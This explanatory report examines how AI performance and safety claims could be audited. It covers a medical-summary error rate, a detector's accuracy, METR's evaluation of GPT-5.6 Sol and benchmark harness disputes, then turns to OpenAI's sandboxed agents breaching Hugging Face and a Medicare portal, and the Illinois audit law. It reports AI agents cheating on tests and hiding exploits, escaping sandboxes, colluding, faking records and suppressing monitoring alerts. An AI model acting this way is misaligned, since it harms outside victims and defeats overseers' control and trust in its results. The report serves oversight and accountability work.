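The settlement instead imposed duties on the company's marketing. Pieces must explain what its metrics mean or have an auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) explains that Pieces must also tell customers about harms it knows of or could reasonably know of, and must not make unsubstantiated claims about accuracy. The terms last five years, though Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the attorney general could rescind them after one year.

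The choice between a definition and an auditor is odd. A hospital can learn from a definition of "severe" which errors Pieces counted, but it can't learn whether Pieces counted them correctly unless someone checks the summaries.

### How many summaries would someone have to check?

Suppose a reviewer checks n summaries and finds no severe errors. If the true error rate is p and the errors are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

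(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. To support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the reviewer therefore needs:

n ≈ 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 clean summaries

If a doctor spent five minutes on each summary, the review would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work. Supporting the company's 2023 claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 would have required only 3,000 clean summaries.

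In practice, 300,000 summaries may be too few. Software with a true rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would make three severe errors on average, and would make none only 5% of the time. It would need a true rate of about 1 in 433,000 to have even odds of a clean result. A single severe error would raise the required sample to about 474,000. And if the doctors overlooked half the severe errors, they would need 600,000 apparently clean summaries.

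The summaries must also be independent, but summaries of the same patient are not. Pieces wrote its first million summaries for about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 each. If the software gets a patient's allergy wrong once, it may repeat the mistake in that patient's later summaries. Counted by patient, an error-free record for all 72,000 would support a claim that the software makes errors for fewer than 1 patient in 24,000.

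Small studies provide little evidence about rare errors. Stanford University (2026) reported physicians' feedback on 100 AI-assisted discharge summaries. The physicians found hallucinations in 2% and no severe harm, but with a sample of 100, the true rate of severe harm could still be as high as 3%. One physician thought a summary was likely to cause moderate harm because it left out a completed course of antibiotics, but independent reviewers judged that it posed no risk. If doctors disagree about such a case, a company could lower its reported rate of severe errors just by changing who grades them.

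An error rate also depends on what is counted. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and classed 44% of those as significant, so about one sentence in 155 contained a significant hallucination. This does not refute Pieces' figure, because the study tested other systems and counted sentences, whereas Pieces may have counted whole summaries. But an auditor who knew of the study would want unusually good evidence before accepting a rate of 1 in 100,000.

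An assurance report on the claim would therefore have to define a severe error and state how many summaries the reviewers checked, how they chose them, who graded them and how many errors they found. It would also have to state which version of the software they tested and whether hospital staff had already corrected the text.

### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The FTC (2025) alleged that the company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of AI-generated text. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found 53% accuracy, close to the 50% a coin toss would get if half the texts came from AI.

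Another party had built the underlying model and trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado had never tested whether it worked as well on the marketing copy and other plain text its customers usually submitted, according to passages of the complaint in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*. The 98% figure may therefore have been about right for academic abstracts, but the company misled customers by advertising it for text on which it had no such result.

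The FTC approved a final order on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Workado may now advertise its tool's accuracy only if it has competent and reliable evidence. The FTC could compare Workado's claim with a test result, which gave it a firmer basis for its case than Texas had published for its own.

An assurance report on the 98% accuracy claim would need to give the accuracy for each type of text and the share of human writing in the test. If people wrote 95% of the test texts, a tool that labelled everything "human" would be 95% accurate without detecting any AI writing. The report would also need to separate human text labelled as AI from AI text labelled as human, since wrongly accusing a student of cheating is worse than missing an AI-written advert.

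### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

In June 2026 the technical evaluator METR tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It used the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this differs from how long the model can keep running.

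Sol often cheated, and METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of secret tests. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

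| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting a stolen answer as a failure seems fair, because the model has not done the task. But it might have been able to do the task without cheating, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Discarding the attempts avoids that judgement, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting them as successes credits the model with software skills it may not have, although finding the exploits also took skill.

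METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Each is an accurate report of what its method produced, but a reader who saw only one could be badly misled. The lowest would put Sol about level with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest amounts to nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The interval of 5 to 40 hours does not prevent this, because it covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR counts cheating as failure.

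METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, would not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Much of the evidence therefore came from the developer, though a reader might assume that an independent measurement supported the conclusion. An assurance practitioner would have to test OpenAI's scores or state that nobody had tested them.

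METR's conclusion also covers less than OpenAI's own classification of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Sol did not reach High, the threshold below Critical, for self-improvement. METR's post gives no view on High, so citing it in support of OpenAI's classification would overstate its finding.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR wrote that the review was meant to protect confidential information and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. It also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on private information. The DSA forbids platforms from influencing their auditors' conclusions, whereas METR had only an informal understanding with OpenAI.

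### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% and 99.9% on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer actions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, launched it in March 2026, when every frontier model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported.

On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published the model's results with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in its memory. The results appear in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

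| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI announced on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A table on the page lists this score next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. OpenAI explains in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness, which changes two settings, but doesn't mention that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness.

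The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra's gain over Sol was 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, when both models used the Standard harness. A reader of the table, which mixes harnesses, would think the gain was 92 points. The outlet admitted that it had repeated the mixed comparison. Its launch story, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, reported that Astra had reached human parity and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had declared the era of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI as capable as a person in every area) at a press briefing. The finding of human parity also came from the Provider Adapter runs. ARC Prize said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

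OpenAI had a serious argument for its choice of harness. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages from long games. The model had to work out each game again every turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes, whereas a human player remembers what they were just thinking. Changing both settings to match OpenAI's own products raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

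ARC Prize had refused to allow custom harnesses because people can build knowledge of a game into them. With a harness handmade for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This objection applies less to OpenAI's two settings, which work the same way in every game. ARC Prize now treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. Someone comparing companies' models needs the Standard score, while a developer who will build on Astra with OpenAI's settings has more reason to use the other score.

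An assurance report would have to give both scores with their harnesses and effort levels, and compare Astra only with models tested in the same way. It would also have to say that each score comes from a single run, because ARC Prize does not average over several. The practitioner might also ask why every Astra result in ARC Prize's table cost more than $17,000 when its testing policy caps any run on these games at $10,000. Either the organisation counts a run differently or it departed from its policy.

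### Figures that changed after the launch

Some of OpenAI's other figures for Astra changed within hours. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the launch page and found that the model's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and then back to 4.2%. Sol's score on a test of recent software vulnerabilities rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said the higher score came from a level of reasoning it did not sell, and the page has since gone back to 5.5%. Not every change favoured Astra, and some scores for Anthropic's models went up.

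OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the figures to give its best estimates. Whether noise can explain the change in the hallucination rate depends on the size of the test. With 200 questions, a measured rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of almost 3 points either way, so noise could explain the difference between that and 2%. With 5,000 questions, the margin is about half a point, and noise would be unlikely to explain it. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation did not give the number of questions.

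The definition of hallucination matters just as much. OpenAI's measure seems to count a model's false claims about its own abilities. On a knowledge test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%.

Reuel and Hardy described a practice called "benchmaxxing", in which companies rerun tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, thought the late changes were normal, because model versions and test settings are still changing in the last days before a launch. He suggested that when a company revises a score, it should state what changed in the test. This would take little effort, and an auditor could check the statement against the company's records.

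### Six kinds of misstatement

Results like these can go wrong in six ways, and an auditor would need different evidence to find each of them.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False number | The published figure differs from the test records | What Texas suspected at Pieces |
| Selective reporting | The company leaves out results that would change the picture | Publishing only the best of five runs |
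| Changed conditions | The result comes from conditions the reader would not expect | Workado's 98%; Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% |
| Weak elicitation | The testers do not bring out what the system can do | Sol's 13.3% on the public games, in OpenAI's view |
| Flawed test | The score does not measure the ability in question | Sol's time horizon |
| Outdated result | The system, or what people can do with it, has changed since the test | A pre-release score for a model that the company has since retrained |

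Some results fit more than one row. If the Standard harness is the right test for Astra, OpenAI changed the conditions. If the Provider Adapter is the right test, the Standard score reflects weak elicitation. The auditor has to know how the reader will use the result before deciding which score is the misstatement.

### Judging materiality by the decision

Financial effect is a poor measure of how much these errors matter. Pieces paid no penalty, and METR's three figures would not show up in OpenAI's accounts either. A better test is whether correcting the error could change a decision that relies on the result. By that test, the difference between a severe error rate of 1 in 100,000 and one of 1 in 1,000 is material even if Pieces loses no money over it. For a hospital that receives 50,000 summaries a year, the lower rate means one bad summary every two years. The higher rate means about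 one a week, and the hospital might then stop letting doctors rely on summaries they had not checked.

A frontier developer's most important decision is often whether to release a model. Suppose a developer has promised to release its next model without extra safeguards only if it is 95% confident that the model would succeed on fewer than 20% of tasks related to making biological weapons. It tests the model on 100 tasks and reports 11 successes. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 19%, so the developer can release the model without extra safeguards.

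If the test logs show 15 successes, the upper end rises to about 23% and the model fails. The false number is material even though it is off by only four tasks. If the developer had reported two successes when there were four, the upper end would be only about 10% and the decision would stand. The auditor should still find out whether somebody changed the figure on purpose, since that person may have changed others. A law against false safety statements, like the one in Illinois, would most obviously apply to this kind of misstatement.

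When a developer reports runs selectively, the auditor should apply the rule to all the runs together. If the developer ran the test five times and got 11, 19, 22, 18 and 24 successes, the average is almost 19 and the upper end is above 20%, so reporting one run and leaving out the other four is material. The auditor can find the missing runs only in the computer logs, because a developer that hides a run is unlikely to list it.

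Changed conditions are material if the model could fail under the conditions of real use. A developer might test a model with its safety filters on and then sell some customers a version without them. The 11 successes would be a correct result for the filtered version, which those customers don't receive.

Weak elicitation needs the most care, because developers' incentives reverse. A developer wants a high score for an advert and will look for the harness that produces one, but it wants a low score on a weapons test and so has little reason to look. If a change of harness can add 37 points on puzzle games, an auditor should ask how much it would add on the weapons tasks. The auditor can't test every elicitation method, but can at least check that the developer tried the ones it uses in its own products. If a developer turned retained reasoning on for the advertised scores and off for the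 weapons test, its evidence would have a material gap.

A flawed test may leave no correct figure to compare with the threshold. The flaw is material if the decision depends on that test, and less so if other sound evidence supports the same decision. METR judged that other evidence did support the same decision about Sol, though an outside reader could not check the scores OpenAI had given METR. METR also warned that a future model that appeared to cheat less might have learned to hide its cheating, which no ordinary test before release could rule out. A lower rate of detected cheating would therefore not be enough to show that the flaw was gone.

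A result can become outdated even when the model stays the same. Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled because OpenAI changed the settings around the model. The auditor should ask whether any new version, tool or method since the test could plausibly take the model past 20%. If so, the developer should repeat the test before relying on the result again.

This approach takes the materiality threshold from a decision that somebody else has to make, whereas the DSA's definition refers back to the auditor's own conclusions. It works only if the developer has stated in advance which result would stop the release. If the developer has promised only to "consider" its test results, the auditor can almost never show that an error would change the decision, so a developer that wants a clean report has a reason to keep its promises vague.

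## OpenAI's agents and the breach of Hugging Face

A safety test can also do harm before it produces any result to misreport. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, programs that work through long tasks without step-by-step instructions, and switched off some of their safeguards to see their full ability. OpenAI ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment it meant to keep separate from the internet. Hundreds of agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

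OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. By its account, the agents used exposed login details and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's live systems, where they took credentials and some internal data and copied four private collections of code. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The research model did most of the damage. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data or its products.

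### Who knew, and when

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The other dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training runs leave each other messages on an internal system and reach the internet without permission | A team inside OpenAI |
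| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags agents' activity, and staff trace it to the security tests | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the internal system | Incident responders, and the software's maker a day later |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
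| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the two events | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' part in the attack | The public |

Once OpenAI had connected its agents to the breach, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. The delay came before that. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 5 July, six days before the breach, responders had evidence that agents had taken over an internal system. They treated this as a security flaw, fixed it and let the tests restart. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that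 the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered.

OpenAI's discovery was also partly luck. The alert on 19 July was about an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says that attack played no part in the Hugging Face breach. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

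### The outside review

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, both published the same outside review on the day OpenAI released its report. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI had asked for the analysis and limited the dates it covered, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

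They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The reviewers also changed the accepted account of the motive. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for the answers, but within hours of setting up their message board they had already worked out how to generate them. Their recorded reasoning shows that they expected a second check, which would reject any answer they had not obtained in the approved way. OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

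The agents' motive matters for preventing another breach. The reviewers pointed to the test itself as the source of the problem. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat and found one another that way. If the agents had wanted the answers, OpenAI could have guarded the answer file instead.

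The reviewers answered seven questions about what the agents did and why. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the strength of its safeguards, and the quality of its investigation and planned repairs. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm it. The account of when OpenAI's staff received warnings and what they did about them therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers.

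This is the main reason not to treat the review as assurance on OpenAI's account of events. An assurance practitioner tests a stated claim against criteria, while these reviewers established facts about the agents' behaviour and called their answers preliminary. Their work was useful, but judging whether OpenAI should have raised the alarm sooner requires evidence about its staff, which the review did not cover.

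Within their scope, the reviewers had unusually good access. They read records of about 1,300 agents, including the models' unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit with a selection of about 285 records. When the reviewers reported gaps, it invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. They could not query the research model and had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask the company for data.

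Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Agents had also faked some entries in about 7% of the records, though every case the reviewers found was a small and obvious experiment. OpenAI copied the message board only after agents had gained administrator rights that could have let them alter it, but the reviewers thought tampering unlikely. These weaknesses probably affect the rough counts of 1,200 and 700 less than the account of motive, which depends more on how the model summarised what it read.

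OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report before publication. It limited quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than 100 in the reviewers' private version, and withheld some context on how it had trained and used the research model. The reviewers stated that, apart from the cuts they marked, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI.

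METR depends on good relations with developers, and the reviewers wrote that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. This worry affected some of their judgement calls, though they stood by their conclusions. Although they had no contract to lose, they could have lost their access, so they faced much the same problem as a paid auditor who hopes for next year's contract.

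METR had described a fuller inquiry, which would examine whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted an investigator with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that the law could require this for incidents above a set severity if developers would not agree to it.

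### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI searched its old records for similar incidents and found one that nobody had noticed. On 18 June an agent had obtained non-public statistics from a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

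Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, reports that OpenAI had given the agent a research task on medical spending. The agent tried one government health agency, failed to get the data it was looking for, and then broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI's security team had a written record of the incident by 12 August. OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later by emailing an inbox that receives security tips from the public.

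Staff at the agency opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, took the portal offline that evening and rated the incident "low" in impact because they had no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. OpenAI was responsible for the four-week delay before the email, but the Australian government spent most of the next nine days on internal checks and briefings.

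Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and said the company's response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to give partial information early. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

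OpenAI can give notice quickly. In July it told the maker of its internal software about a security flaw within a day of finding the damage. Researchers have a well-established custom of reporting flaws to software makers, but none existed for telling a foreign government that a company's own test had broken into the government's website. Kwon cited the novelty of the situation as part of his explanation.

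### Which trigger would have brought earlier notice?

The table applies different escalation triggers to the dates in both cases and shows when, at the latest, each would have required OpenAI to tell someone outside the company.

| Trigger | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Material effect on OpenAI's accounts | No notice | No notice |
| Confirmed entry into an outsider's system, 30 days to report | 19 August | 11 September |
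| Confirmed entry into an outsider's system, 3 days to report | 23 July | 15 August |
| Agents found evading the limits of a test, 3 days to report | 30 June | 15 August, if OpenAI found out only on 12 August |
| Actual notice | 20 July | 10 September |

A 30-day deadline for giving notice, like the one in Facebook's 2019 privacy order, would have made no difference, because OpenAI's email to Australia would have met it with a day to spare. A three-day deadline would have brought the Medicare notice forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI gave notice as soon as it had confirmed the breach.

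Only a trigger based on the agents' escape from their limits would have worked before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff had evidence of this on 27 June, two weeks beforehand. There was no victim to warn at that point, so the notice would have had to go to the board, a regulator or an outside auditor. (Whether the breach itself was a reportable incident under state law depends on how each statute defines one.)

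Notice alone might not have prevented the breach. The on-call staff knew more about the test than any regulator would have, and they thought it could continue. A regulator with a three-day-old report might well have accepted their view. A more direct rule would have required someone outside the testing team to approve the restart on 7 July after seeing the evidence from 5 July. That person could have asked whether OpenAI had repaired one flaw or had stopped agents from looking for others.

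The broader trigger would also produce more reports. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. A regulator could read 80 reports but not a report on every attempt to cheat on a test, which OpenAI describes as a common problem in training and evaluation. The trigger would therefore need to cover agents that get past a security control and exclude those that only try to improve their score.

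OpenAI is drawing up its own triggers. Under its plan, monitoring software will alert its own staff to signs such as agents evading controls or coordinating without permission. In the most severe cases, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The plan provides for telling affected outsiders only "where appropriate". OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the outside reviewers were not asked to check this.

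None of these rules can take effect until somebody notices the problem. The Medicare breach went unnoticed for 55 days, almost twice as long as OpenAI then took to report it. Monitoring can also fail. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the state's lawsuit as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). To find such activity, an auditor would have had to sample the underlying records instead of waiting for alerts.

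### The costs beside OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). This figure scales recent revenue up to a full year and is not an audited total. At 0.5% of revenue, the materiality threshold would again be $200 million.

The largest cost that OpenAI has disclosed is the search for other incidents. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models examine old records, Information Age reported. At that rate:

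$200 million ÷ $500,000 a day = 400 days

A full year of searching would cost about $183 million, which is close to the threshold. But OpenAI began spending this money because it had discovered the Hugging Face breach, so an auditor could not have used the cost to detect the breach. On 27 June the only cost to measure was some staff time. When OpenAI's staff recorded the Medicare breach in August, it had cost the company almost nothing. The cost of the search is also not a misstatement if OpenAI records it correctly.

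OpenAI nevertheless called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Pauses, investigations and a lawsuit

OpenAI made costly decisions without any financial threshold requiring them. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in another training run bypassed its internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work that gave its most capable models access to tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent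 bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The lost sales could far exceed the cost of the search, but they would not appear in the accounts, just as the growth Wells Fargo lost under its asset cap did not appear in its accounts.

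These decisions are good evidence that a developer may respond to public harm even when the direct cost is small. They are weaker evidence that it will respond in time, since all came after Hugging Face announced the attack. The release was shelved after new test results, so the breach may have had little to do with that decision. The FTC's investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, which became public at the end of September, is even weaker evidence. It began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026).

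State officials responded to the breach itself. In August, a coalition of attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI, as the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how closely it controlled its tests, broke its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI replied that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

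California's allegation about misleading statements comes closest to alleging a false safety claim. It does not depend on what the breach cost Hugging Face, but the state must show that the assurances were misleading, and no court has yet ruled on whether they were.

California wants court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. There are two named defendants. If the court treated each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would be:

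80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That is 0.2% of the $200 million threshold. If each of a million misled customers instead counted as a violation, the total would be $5 billion, or 25 times the threshold. Four months after the agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's auditor has to ask the company and its lawyers which outcome is more likely.

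## The Illinois law on annual audits of frontier developers

Illinois will be the first American state to require an outside auditor to check how developers manage the dangers of their models. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents began their breach of Hugging Face. From 1 January 2028, the largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the auditor must check compliance with that ban. Unlike the financial auditor, this auditor will therefore have a reason to open the evaluation logs.

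### Which developers and which risks

The Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers need an auditor. These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

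Responsibility is less clear when one company modifies another's model. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, would have exempted the original developer from responsibility for versions made by unaffiliated companies. Legislators dropped that passage from the final text.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

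- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Act does not count lost equity value as property damage, so a scandal that reduced a developer's market value by $10 billion would not count towards the Act's threshold, even though the loss would be highly material to investors. A danger to 51 people who own no shares could meet the threshold without affecting the accounts. The threshold resembles impact materiality but covers only disasters, so a model that injured 10,000 people in 10,000 separate incidents would fall outside the definition.

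### The auditor's job under section 10(d)

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no state official has to approve the choice.

The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not specify whether a consulting contract or free use of a developer's models counts as a financial interest. METR and Redwood received free use of OpenAI's models. The Act also does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose findings it disliked.

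The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. Unlike the EU's rules for platform audits, the provision does not mention access to staff, premises or test environments. The developer may require the auditor to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep copies will have little evidence to show anyone who later questions the audit.

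The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10, and must set out any "material deviations" with recommendations. The Illinois General Assembly defined neither term. Suppose a developer publishes a change to its safety framework one day late and also skips a weapons test that the framework requires before a release. An auditor who counted requirements might call this substantial compliance, because the developer missed only two of dozens of duties. It would be more sensible to ask, as with a misreported test result, whether each deviation could have changed a decision. By that standard, only the skipped test is material.

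The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has given senior staff responsibility for "such implementation" and the power to carry it out. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) takes "such implementation" to mean implementation of the safety framework, and notes that the Act does not define internal controls. At Wells Fargo, KPMG had to assess only the controls over financial reporting. An auditor in Illinois could ask whether the head of safety can delay a launch, and look for a case in which that happened.

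### What the audit covers

The Act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning section 10, and DLA Piper reads it the same way. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations in general. Section 10 contains the duties to publish and follow a safety framework, to publish a report with each new model, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using models internally. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so the audit requirement does not cover it.

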